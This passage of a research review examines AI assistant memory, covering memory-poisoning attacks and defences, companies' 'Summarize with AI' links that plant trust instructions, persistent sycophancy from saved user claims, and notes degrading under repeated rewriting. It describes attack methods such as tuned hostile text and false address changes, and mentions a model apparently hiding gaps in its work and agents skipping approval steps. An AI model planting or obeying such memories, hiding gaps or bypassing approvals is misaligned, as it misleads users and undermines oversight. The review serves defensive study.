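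Torres and colleagues therefore check each candidate entry just before the agent stores it. In the strictest version of their defence, a model scores the entry on seven points, including who sent it and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model then checks for signs that the text has misled the first. With three of the four models tested, this version let in an average of 15% of the hostile entries. With Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, it let in 77%. Adding another check at retrieval brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12%, or 20% with Llama. The defence reduced answer quality slightly, typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

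However, the attacker in that experiment didn't know about the defence, which can matter a lot. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) added optimized warnings to the assistant's system prompt, after which Kimi K2.6 stored only 6% of the hostile memories. When they tuned the attack against those warnings, the model stored 65%.

### A separate summarizer as a filter

A separate summarizer has no goal in the conversation, so it lacks the motive that GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have had for hiding gaps. But an outside attack still works if the summarizer mistakes a stranger's claim for something the user wants remembered.

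Pulipaka and colleagues directly compared an assistant that saved memories itself with a setup in which a separate memory manager decided what to save after the assistant had replied. The table shows how often a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances was saved across 500 documents. The simple attack hid the false claim in a fake user review, while the tuned attack used wording that the researchers had refined through many rounds of automated trial and error.

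| Assistant | Simple attack, assistant writes | Simple attack, manager writes | Tuned attack, assistant writes | Tuned attack, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 2% | 99% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 3% | 99.8% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.2% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 4% | 89% | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63% | 2% | 95% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 5% | 96% | 86% |

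The manager stopped nearly all the simple attacks, including those that had worked on most documents with three of the assistants. It lowered the tuned attack's average only from 91% to 65%, so an attacker who can plant the same text in several documents will probably still get through.

The manager received the conversation but not the document, so the false memory could only reach it through the assistant's reply. This would explain why the results in the last column range from 14% to 86%, even though none of those assistants wrote to memory. A manager given only the user's messages would probably have stopped most of these attacks.

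Rewriting an entry before storing it gives some protection too. Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems and found that agents stored about 98% of the hostile content on average. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, the two that transform text before saving it, stored less than all of it. But an attacker can write text that stays effective after it is rewritten. *MemMorph* (2026) planted records meant to influence which tool an agent chooses. The records succeeded in 68% to 80% of tests with Mem0 and more than 67% of the time with two other memory systems.

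*Membrane* (2026), which studied a safety filter that learns from past cases, provides the clearest evidence for limiting write access. Poisoned cases raised the filter's rate of wrongly refused requests from 10.8% to 15.4% when they had to pass through the normal learning process, and to 32.1% when the attacker could write directly to the store.

### Same model, different model or fixed fields

Summarizers commonly run on the same model as the assistant. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses this arrangement for a running summary of a discussion. Text that manipulates one copy of the model may also manipulate the other. Using a different model for the summarizer might help, but there doesn't seem to be a published test that changes only whether the two models are the same.

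The closest test is by Pulipaka and colleagues, who tried different models as the manager and found that the share of hostile memories stored ranged from 24.3% to 63.8%. The choice of model clearly matters, but these results don't show whether a manager does better because it differs from the assistant or because it is harder to fool in general.

The attack also casts doubt on the idea that different models make independent mistakes. A Moonshot AI model wrote the hostile wording, a GLM model was the practice target, and two Claude models helped pick the best version. That version then worked on GPT-5.5 almost every time. A developer choosing a summarizer should probably pick the model that best resists such attacks, even if the assistant already uses it.

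The third option is a summarizer that can only fill in a form, with fields such as name, time zone and diet. This design also seems to be untested on an assistant's memory. Some systems, including MemoryOS, have structured user profiles, but *InjecMEM* (2026) mainly attacked MemoryOS's topic summaries.

A form should block many attacks because it has no field for a favourite brand, a trusted website or a step to add to every backup. If it offers 40 time zones and 10 diets, those two fields have 400 possible combinations, which is less than nine bits of information. The name field needs a limit on length and characters, or an instruction could fit there.

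Attackers can still put a false value in one of the form's fields. Pulipaka and colleagues found invented personal details harder to plant than product promotion or sabotage of the user's work, so a form would keep out some of the memories that are easiest to plant. But a false dietary entry could endanger a user with an allergy, and every useful field the developer adds gives attackers another value to falsify.

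A scoring rule that Torres and colleagues tested illustrates the problem. This milder version of their defence gives each candidate entry a risk score:

risk = type × (1 − origin)

An instruction has a type score of 1, and a contact detail has a type score of 0.1. An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. The rule rejects entries with a risk of 0.6 or more. It therefore blocks an instruction from that sender (risk 0.8) but accepts a new email address for a colleague (risk 0.08) if the entry also seems useful. Yet the researchers give a false change of address as an example of an attack, because the agent may later send confidential messages to that address. A form with a contacts field would have the same weakness unless it checked the source of each value.

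A form can only record what fits its fields, so it could record that the user is vegetarian, but not that they eat fish when travelling or that a project's tests need Redis.

### Companies that write to other people's assistants

Businesses already try to plant memories in deployed products. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days, and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. Many of the links were attached to a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. When a user clicks the button, their assistant opens with a prefilled request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

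All the companies were real businesses. Some of the tools for making these buttons are free and advertised as a way to get cited by AI. Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved memories, but it didn't report how many of the 50 prompts had worked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and when Microsoft tested its Copilot, several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred.

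Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attacks on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that live products are vulnerable, but an average attack would succeed less often because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments.

Having the summarizer read only the user's messages would help against hostile documents, but it doesn't stop these buttons. The link fills in the user's side of the conversation, so the summarizer receives the company's instruction as if the user had typed it. Software could avoid this by marking any text that came from a link and asking the user before saving anything from it. The user would then at least see the request, though the earlier experiment with permission prompts suggests that many would click yes.

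## Persistent sycophancy: a user's claim saved and read back as fact

A false entry can also come from a user who sincerely believes it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the evidence points the other way. Without memory, the model's agreement stays in one conversation. If the assistant saves the user's claim to memory, it can read the claim as established fact in a later session.

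Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, call this persistent sycophancy. In their main example, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and that people should deal with a cluttered room by cataloguing and storing every item, a method the user calls "Sentimental Archiving". The agent notes in its user profile that the user prefers this method. In a new chat, the user asks for the opening of a decluttering guide for clients and doesn't mention the method. The agent tells the clients to catalogue everything.

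Most of the defences discussed so far would miss this note. It contains no hostile text for a detector to find. A memory writer that reads only the user's messages would still record the claim, and a check that compares entries with the user's own words would approve it, because the user did say it. The assistant contributes by deciding whether to save the claim and how to word the note.

### How PASB works

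Mao and colleagues built the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB) from 100 claims. Half came from *PersistBench* and half from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. For the forum claims, the top comment served as the correct view.

The researchers worded each claim in four ways: as a passing opinion, as a note the user had written, as a fact about the situation, and as a procedure for future tasks. They also delivered each version in four ways: all at once, built up over five messages, scattered among small talk, or saved for the last message. This gives 1,600 tasks.

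In each task, the agent goes through the five-message chat and can save anything to memory. The software then wipes the conversation, keeps the memory files, and opens a new chat with three neutral questions. Sixteen models did this in both HERMES and OpenClaw, the two agents from the previous section.

Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four measures: whether it sided with the user's view, used the claim in its reasoning, presented the claim as fact, or took it further than the user had. A run fails on a measure if any of its three answers scores at least 3. The headline figure is the average of the four failure rates. The bar for failure is fairly low, because an answer that treats the claim as an equally valid alternative gets a 3 on the first measure. On 50 tasks that people also scored, Kimi's scores were within one point of theirs for 88% of answers, but a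 one-point difference can change a pass to a failure.

The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. When the claim wasn't saved, the new chat had no record of it, so 35.6% is roughly how often answers match the user's view anyway. The wording of some questions encourages this. For example, one user who thinks it's unfair that their sister got a free car later asks what to say to her "so the car thing actually gets addressed", which assumes there is something to address.

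Agents saved the claim in about 40% of runs, so even if the notes caused the whole gap, preventing them would have lowered the overall failure rate only from about 48% to 36%.

Newer models failed much less often. On HERMES, GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 15.2%. Across the four families with an older and a newer generation, the older models failed 75.9% of the time with a saved claim and 47.3% without one. For the newer models, those rates were 40.8% and 16.8%. Mao and colleagues stress that the failure rate with a saved claim has grown from 1.6 to 2.4 times the rate without one. However, the gap between the two rates has narrowed slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points.

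### Whether saving causes the failure

The agents chose which claims to save, which may partly explain the gap between 68.1% and 35.6%. A model that readily agrees with users may save more of their claims and also side with users more often later. When agents challenged the claim in the first chat, 21.6% of runs later failed, compared with 69.5% when they agreed to remember or apply it. Agents that agreed saved the claim 68.6% of the time.

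Mao and colleagues found a gap of 28.4 points among runs of the same task, which share a claim, and 25.3 points among runs of the same model in the same agent. Neither comparison holds both the claim and the model fixed, because each model attempted each task only once in each agent.

Kimi wasn't told which model had written an answer, but its instructions included the agent's saved files, which showed whether the claim was there. This may have made Kimi more likely to find the claim's influence, which would make the gap look too large. The automatic check for saved claims also seems to miss some. Among runs where the agent had agreed to remember the claim, a separate reading of the files found an overstated version in 75.2%, more than the share in which the check found any version. Missed claims would make the gap look too small.

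The wording of the claims is a better test because the researchers assigned it. On HERMES, agents saved 23% of the claims worded as opinions and 74% of those worded as notes. In the later chat, they sided with the user in 43% of runs with opinions and 68% of runs with notes. The original wording doesn't appear in the later chat, so unless the questions there also differed, the extra failures came from differences in the saved files. There was about one extra failure for every two extra claims saved.

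The same calculation gives a much smaller effect on OpenClaw. Wording a claim as a procedure instead of an opinion raised the share of claims saved from 7% to 77%, but the share of runs in which the agent sided with the user rose only from about 44% to 52%. That is one extra failure for every eight extra saved claims. OpenClaw's agent reads its memory only when it searches, which may explain the difference. Both estimates are rough because the wording also affects what kind of note the agent writes.

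### Experiments that supplied the memory

Other researchers decided for themselves what was in memory, which removes the problem of agents choosing what to save.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, ran the 200 sycophancy tests from *PersistBench* on OpenClaw and three memory systems. The average rate of sycophantic failure across six models rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. Averaging the paper's detailed results gives slightly higher figures, 39.8% to 45.1%. The rate rose most for the smallest model, Qwen-3-8B, from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%, but the average still roughly doubles without that model. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 2.5% to about 8%.

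*PersistBench* reports far higher rates, with a median of 97% across 18 models. Its researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail, then had people check that they were realistic. All the memories went into the prompt, and a model failed a test if any of its three answers was sycophantic. A 97% failure rate under that rule could mean that as few as 69% of single answers were sycophantic. The set-up clearly matters a great deal, since Gemini 3 Pro failed all of these tests in *PersistBench* but 36% to 44% of them in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the software retrieved only some of the memories. *PersistBench* also found that turning memory off reduced sycophancy substantially.

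For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students put their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the narrator had done something wrong.

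| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

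These profiles weren't meant to contain any claim about the conflict in question, so the models weren't repeating a saved belief. Three of them seem to have become more lenient just from knowing something about the user or being told to personalize. Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction to personalize was the cause, since it came with the profile but not with the full history.

The four experiments therefore measure different things:

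| Experiment | Where the stored text came from | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| PASB | The agent's own notes on one chat | How often agents save a claim, and how they answer later |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test memories passed through real memory systems | The effect of stored beliefs that the software retrieves |
| *PersistBench* | Test memories chosen because they cause failures | How models cope with especially difficult memories |
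| Jain and colleagues | Profiles distilled from real conversations | The effect of general information about the user |

Together, they are good evidence that stored beliefs cause some of the sycophancy, at least in models prone to it. PASB also reports that agents write such notes without a researcher planting them.

### Persona drift

A stored summary might also cause persona drift, a gradual change in an assistant's manner or stated character. Suppose a user likes blunt answers. The assistant notes this and becomes blunter, the user replies more bluntly too, and the next summary describes the user as someone who can't stand politeness.

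Drift can also happen within one long chat, as the model picks up the tone of the earlier messages, but that kind normally ends with the session. Drift through a summary carries over into new chats, so the user can't get away from it by starting one. Some profiles, like Willison's, have a section for the assistant's manner.

Jain and colleagues come closest to separating the two. Each student had one continuous conversation with the chatbot, so the full history resembles a very long chat, while the profile resembles a new session with a stored summary. For three of the five models, the profile had the larger effect on agreement. Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse, although the researchers had to discard 38% of its full-history contexts because they made the model produce gibberish. The study covers a single pass from history to summary to answer, so it can't show whether the effect grows when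 later conversations feed into later summaries.

Zhang and colleagues measured how memory changed agents' conduct. They stored everyday user traits, such as impatience, then gave the agents unrelated work with settings for things like logging, approval and undoing changes. Their detailed results show that, on average, agents departed from the appropriate settings in 39% of tests without memory and in 61% to 76% with it. (Their introduction gives 5.1% for the rate without memory, which doesn't match.) An impatient user may well want shorter emails but probably doesn't want an agent to skip approval. Again, the change came from one set of memories and didn't build up over time.

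A simulation in Li's *AutoPersonas* (2026) did run for longer. Eight models each generated 40 days in the life of a fictional character, with earlier events feeding into later ones. The characters' lives became repetitive, and within 11 days every model was repeating more than 90% of its action categories within a rolling five-day period. Li blames both the models' preference for likely events and the influence of stored summaries, but the test doesn't separate the two. The simulation also had no user, and Li's company sells a remedy without disclosing how it works. If the result applies to assistants at all, it suggests that summaries can make a character rigid as well as cause it to drift.

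### Labels, opinions and confirmation

Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. Three of them added two messages between the first chat and the second. The table gives the failure rates when the second chat stayed on the same topic.

| Remedy | HERMES | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
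| The agent is told to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Taking the claim back helped least, presumably because the agent often left the note unchanged. Asking for a correction worked better, even though about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the files afterwards. The agent may have kept the claim but added a qualification. If so, the wording of a note matters as well as its existence.

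One way to control that wording is to label each entry with its source. In 38.8% of PASB runs, the stored version gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. One user described bankruptcy as a strategic "reset button" for business owners. OpenClaw with Qwen-3.5-27B recorded this as part of the user's business background and philosophy, and its later answers got the worst score on all four measures. Software could prevent this by storing the user's exact sentence and its date in a field that the model can't edit. A later rewrite of the notes may still lose the label, though.

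"User said" is too weak a label by itself. The note about Sentimental Archiving already described it as the user's preference, and the agent still imposed it on clients. A more useful entry would be "The user believes that nothing should be thrown away. Applies to the user's own home. Not checked." Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates in the table, but it also casts doubt on notes about allergies, and Mao and colleagues didn't measure how much it reduced useful personalization. In *PersistBench*, telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary made them safer but less helpful. A prompt that separated relevant memories from irrelevant ones, and warned against treating opinions as facts, balanced safety and helpfulness better.

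The second option is to leave opinions out of memory. In one PASB task, a user describes anxiety and procrastination as products of capitalism and later asks for help with a journal entry about not painting. Two agents that had saved nothing about the user's politics gave ordinary journaling advice. But a rule against saving opinions only works if the agent recognises them, and OpenClaw's agents saved the same claims eleven times as often when the user presented them as procedures. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced saving by only about two fifths. Failures fell from 35.3% to 29.3% on HERMES and from 36.5% to 29.9% on OpenClaw, about as much as they did after two messages of correction. Some opinions are also worth saving, since a user who hates minimalism will want different furniture suggestions.

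Asking the user to confirm an entry works for facts about the user, such as whether they are vegetarian or have ever been to Turkey. It doesn't work for claims about the world, because a user who believes that nothing should be thrown away will confirm a note that says so, and the assistant may then give the note even more weight. The assistant could instead ask about scope, for example, "Should I recommend this to your clients as well?" Before asking, it could also mention that professional organizers advise the opposite, so that the user at least considers the disagreement when answering and the note reflects it.

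## Repeated rewriting of memory: an experiment with append-only controls

Notes can get worse even when everything they come from is true. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave models correct solutions to puzzles, had them turn the solutions into notes, and then had them update the notes again and again. The notes helped at first and later lost much of their value. The researchers also restricted how the model could edit and delete its notes, which makes this a direct test of write limits. (A different group, whose first author is also a Zhang, ran some of the sycophancy tests in the previous section.)

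### A stream of puzzles

The test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows several grids before and after a change, and the model must work out the rule and write a short program that applies it.

A generator builds every rule from two parts. The first selects objects in the grid, such as the largest object, everything of a certain colour, or everything inside a frame. The second changes them, for example by recolouring them or hollowing them out. There are six ways to select objects, which the researchers call families, and seven ways to change them. Because the researchers know the family of every puzzle, they can tell when a note mixes up two families.

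At each update, a model reads its existing notes and new puzzles with their solutions, then writes a complete replacement for the notes. It can keep a note, merge several, write a new one, or drop one by leaving it out. In one logged update, the model read two puzzles about frames, wrote two notes about them, and dropped its only other note, which covered a different family of puzzles.

In one-pass consolidation, the model gets the whole pool of solved puzzles at once and writes its notes from that. In streaming, it gets the same puzzles one at a time or in small batches and updates its notes each time. An assistant in daily use gets its conversations over time, so it has to stream unless it keeps the raw records and occasionally rebuilds its notes from all of them.

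The model was given correct solutions, so any faults in its notes had to come from the way it turned those solutions into notes. When an agent learns from its own attempts, its notes may be bad simply because the attempts were.

### What happened to the 19 solved problems

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it consolidate the correct solutions to those puzzles into notes and tested it on the same puzzles again. With notes written in one pass, it still solved all 19 (18, according to an appendix). With notes updated after every puzzle, it solved only 10 (52.6%) by the tenth round.

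Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of these problems, but that is roughly the share it still solved. Their introduction gives a failure rate of 46%, which is much closer to the result of 10 solved out of 19.

The researchers also repeated the experiment ten times. Streamed notes again led to success on about half the problems (55.8%), but one-pass notes averaged only 70.0%. The gap between the schedules was therefore about 14 points, down from 47 in the first run, but still too large for variation between runs to explain. The original 100% was too high because the researchers had picked problems that GPT-5.4 happened to solve, and it probably wouldn't solve all of them every time even without memory.

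A second test used 33 problems that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without memory.

| Notes | Average success over ten runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the problems | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The 33 out of 33 result follows from how the researchers chose the problems. The change after one pass is more surprising, because average success had barely fallen, yet GPT-5.4 failed 11 problems in all ten runs. It must have succeeded about 83% of the time on the other 22, well above its average without notes. The notes seem to have made it more reliable on most problems but unable to solve the rest. After nine more passes, its success rate on the problems it could still solve had dropped to about 64%.

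### How a correct note does harm

In one run, the model made ten passes through 19 problems from all six families, updating its notes after each problem. At the end, only one note remained, which described how to solve problems from one family by taking the largest object as a frame, erasing everything outside it, and hollowing out whatever is inside.

GPT-5.4 then got a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without notes, it wrote an eight-line program that was right on all ten test grids. With the note, it wrote a program that looked for a frame and hollowed out the objects inside, which failed on all ten. The note was accurate about the puzzles it came from, but the model applied it to a different kind of puzzle.

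Zhang and colleagues trace such failures to three kinds of mistake. One is misgrouping, which means merging experiences that don't share a rule, as when lessons from six families end up in one entry. The model can tell the families apart if it has time. When it could choose what to keep, it eventually stored clean examples of all six, after 71 updates and 568 puzzles. But it often merged lessons from different families when it had to consolidate at every update.

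Overgeneralizing means losing the conditions under which a lesson applies. GPT-5 mini took notes on a puzzle about recolouring the largest object, then rewrote them 50 times. The first version mentioned size, but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a solver couldn't tell which attribute to measure. ChatGPT's note about lentils, mentioned earlier, was a milder case.

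Overfitting is the opposite problem. After many updates on puzzles from one family, the model still did well on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Notes about simulated housework got worse in similar ways. GPT-5.4 wrote ten notes from 768 records of successful tasks, and a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, then rewrote the memory 200 times as it received more records. The largest of three test models solved 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final ones and 19 without notes. By then, 21 of the 38 notes began with advice to light up objects with a desk lamp, which mattered in only 8 of the 48 tasks, and two notes were identical. In a related run, a single update merged 50 notes into one, and each test model then solved between 6 and 13 fewer tasks. A stronger model might have managed these memories better, so the housework results are weaker evidence about the best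 current systems.

Rewriting can also make a note look better supported than it is. ExpeL, a memory system that also appeared in the poisoning tests, keeps a count of votes for each note. Its top note about housework had 99 votes, but the model had rewritten it into at least three different ideas without resetting the count. The final version was advice so general that it would fit almost any task. An append-only rule would prevent this, because votes would stay with the text they were cast for.

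The researchers also used an automated search to find a better prompt, which raised the success rate with the damaged notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. It told the solver to treat any note as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. The remedy that worked best in the sycophancy tests was similar, in that it treated every note as unverified.

### Which part of the update does the damage

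An update could harm memory in three ways. The model may lose information when it first turns a solution into a note. Its earlier notes may influence how it writes new ones. Or it may damage a good note by rewording it.

To separate these, Zhang and colleagues ran the same 400 puzzles in the same order under different rules. GPT-5.4 received one puzzle at a time and had to write notes after each. The table shows how many new puzzles from the same families it then solved. Without any memory, it solved 38.6%.

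| What the update may do | Success after 400 puzzles | Gain over rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite notes in place | 43.2% | |
| Add notes only, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% | +6.8 points |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% | +20.8 points |
| Add notes only, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% | +26.8 points |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% | +33.4 points |

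The ordinary append-only version protects stored notes from damage. But the model still reads them when it writes the next one, so an early mistake can spread to later notes. Hiding the earlier notes while the model writes removes that influence, and the solver still gets all of them. Hidden append-only notes still score 6.6 points below raw records, and this gap comes from turning each solution into a note in the first place. The version with deletion tests whether the harm comes from removing notes or from rewording them.

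Append-only storage alone closes about a fifth of the gap between rewriting and raw records. Hiding the earlier notes adds 20 points, almost three times the gain from append-only storage. In the notation used earlier, a new entry still depends on M(t) under the append-only rule, but depends only on the new material once the earlier notes are hidden.

An assistant in ordinary use couldn't separate the two as cleanly, because a summarizer that reads the assistant's replies can pick up the old notes again. This didn't happen with the puzzles, because their solutions came from outside.

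The 6.8-point gain may not be real. The 43.2% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, while the 50.0% looks like a single run on 50 puzzles. The gain from hiding the notes is more convincing. The version with hidden notes scored 70% to 72% after 100, 200 and 400 puzzles, while the version with visible notes scored 48% to 54%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting in place is the most damaging part of the update and that banning it recovers "most of the gap". This holds only when the model can still delete notes. That version recovers 20.8 of the 33.4 points, while the append-only version, which also bans deletion, does 14 points worse.

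An online shopping test suggests why deletion is useful. One of the agent's eight notes was to go to the next page of results if the first had no plausible match, with no guidance on when to stop. The researchers removed this note by hand and kept the other seven. GPT-5.4 mini then made 14 perfect purchases out of 50, up from 7, and clicked to another page 181 times, down from 421. A strictly append-only memory that puts every note into the prompt would have kept this note in the prompt permanently.

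A developer could probably get much of this benefit by letting the model mark a note as withdrawn. The software would stop retrieving the note but keep its text for later checking. The model would gain some control over what it reads, but it couldn't hide what it had written. The experiment didn't test this compromise.

Hiding the earlier notes also has a drawback, because a model without access to its old notes can't check new ones for repetition. With eight puzzles per update, the hidden version accumulated nearly five times as many notes as the visible one, and they eventually outgrew the context window. By then it had also lost its advantage, scoring 56% against 58% after 200 puzzles. The researchers see this version as a diagnostic tool and don't recommend deploying it.

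Updating less often helped even when the model could still rewrite its memory. Ordinary rewriting reached 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update, compared with 43.2% with one puzzle per update. With larger batches, the model makes fewer rewrites and sees more examples at once, so it can group them better. This result favours a background process that waits for more material, such as Claude's old daily summary, over one that saves notes throughout a chat.

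### Agents that managed their own memory

The update procedure may have been badly designed, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a capable agent would do better if it could decide for itself how to update its memory. They used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its notes. They ran it with four models at their maximum reasoning budgets and tested each on 50 puzzles.

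| Model | Without memory | At its peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still ended eight points above its level without memory, although the caption to these results describes every model as ending at or below that level. Its notes were still useful after 400 steps, though less so than at their peak.

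Peak scores tend to overstate performance, because the highest of several noisy measurements is often a lucky one. GPT-5.5's peak is only one puzzle above its score without memory. The combined totals for the four models are steadier. They solved 84 of 200 puzzles without memory, 111 at their peaks and 78 at the end. The early benefit and its later loss both look real. It is less certain that the final notes were worse than none, since the final total was only six puzzles below the total without memory.

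The researchers found the same pattern of a peak followed by a decline in seven published memory systems, including Letta and Mem0, although not in every setting. For example, LangMem's notes showed no decline on the shopping task when Claude Sonnet 5 used them.

In another version of the puzzle test, the model could keep raw records, delete them, or turn them into notes. It filled the space for raw records whether the limit was 50 or 100, and wrote few notes. Removing the option to write notes did no harm, but when the solver was given only the notes, it did about as well as it did without memory. The ten-run averages don't show the doubling in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for agents with this choice over agents forced to consolidate. With one puzzle per update, agents with the choice scored 49.0% and those forced to consolidate scored 43.2%. With eight puzzles per update, the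 agents forced to consolidate did better, at 47.8% against 39.8%.

### Beyond the puzzles

The experiment involved no personal assistants or real users. The puzzles have fixed rules, so a correct note about them stays correct. The test therefore couldn't detect the benefit of revising notes as a user's life changes, or the difficulty of choosing between an old note and a newer one that contradicts it.

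The other tasks were closer to everyday work, but still simulated. On housework, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 52% of the time without memory, 91% with the full set of separate task records, and between 57% and 75% with three systems that extract lessons from those records. The differences were smaller in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% there with notes from ACE, one of the three systems, and at most 70% with the records.

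Outside the puzzles, the "raw" records were mostly summaries written by a model, one per task, which the software never merged. Their good results suggest that summarizing a single session may be fairly safe, and that combining sessions and rewriting the result is riskier. This is an argument for having an assistant save one dated summary per conversation and leave it unchanged.

Such a diary still grows without limit. In a test of long prompts, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, so a million-token context window would be full after roughly 1,600 puzzles. Increasing the number of puzzles from 400 to 1,200 lowered GPT-5.4's success by only 2.2 points, so long prompts are unlikely to have caused the decline with rewritten notes.

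But GPT-5.4 solved only 43.4% of puzzles in that test with 400 randomly chosen examples and their solutions in the prompt, compared with 76.6% for raw records in the main experiment. The prompts or the test puzzles may have differed. Even so, the gap is a reason not to expect every collection of old records to help as much. Once the collection outgrows the context window, the software has to select from it, so the result depends on retrieval again.

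Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to condense their raw records. They recommend keeping the records as evidence and consolidating selectively, some time after the event. *TrustMem* (2026) tries to improve the consolidation itself by training the model that writes the memory to avoid corrupting, omitting or inventing information. If that works well enough, developers would have less reason to restrict rewriting for accuracy, though they might still want to restrict it so that a model can't erase the evidence of what it did.

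## Keeping only the raw record: how errors still return

Raw records worked best in the puzzle experiment, but every solution in those records was correct. An assistant's transcripts also contain its mistakes, which it can copy in later sessions even if no model writes a lesson or a summary.

### Agents copy the runs they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that store past tasks together with their own output. One writes code to answer questions about patients' health records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network from traffic data. For each new task, the software retrieves one to four similar past tasks as examples.

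The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the output from the retrieved task. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the earlier output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the software stores the new result too, the agent can then draw on two bad examples in later tasks.

The researchers compared four rules for adding records. Each agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and started with the same 100 or 180 records under every rule. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

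| Which new records the software adds | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model judges good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding nothing to memory makes it effectively read-only, and adding everything makes it effectively append-only. The append-only version did 8 points worse than the read-only version on driving and 4 points worse on health records, with almost no difference on network attacks.

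The last rule worked best for all three agents. Xiong and colleagues describe it as human evaluation, but they simulated the human by comparing each output with the correct answer. Real reviewers rarely have the correct answer, and the testers who approved Claude Code's commands missed most of the dangerous ones. A model's judgement is easier to get. Compared with adding nothing, it nearly doubled accuracy on health records but did worse on driving.

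To see how much of the harm came from wrong outputs, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the correct path in place of its own. This error-free version had a higher success rate from the start. When the agent stored everything or relied on the model's judgement, the gap widened as the tasks went on. With the strict rule, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the correct paths.

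Read-only memory avoids this accumulation, but it still contains any errors in its starting records. When the researchers added random noise to the driving agent's starting records, the agent's performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

Removing bad records later also helped when the judge was reliable. With the strict check, dropping records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the three scores to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. With a language model as the judge, the same method lowered the driving score from 37.0% to 34.0% and the network score from 60.7% to 53.1%. An append-only store could only mark such records as withdrawn.

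Even a perfect check of the answer can miss a faulty method. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list the code repositories a user had contributed to that had more than 100 stars. There were none, so "N/A" was correct, and a model that could see this answer wrote a lesson about returning "N/A" when no repository passes the threshold. On three related tasks, where the right answer did name repositories, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" in all 24 attempts. A raw transcript of a lucky success would pass the same check, and an agent that follows stored examples might copy it too.

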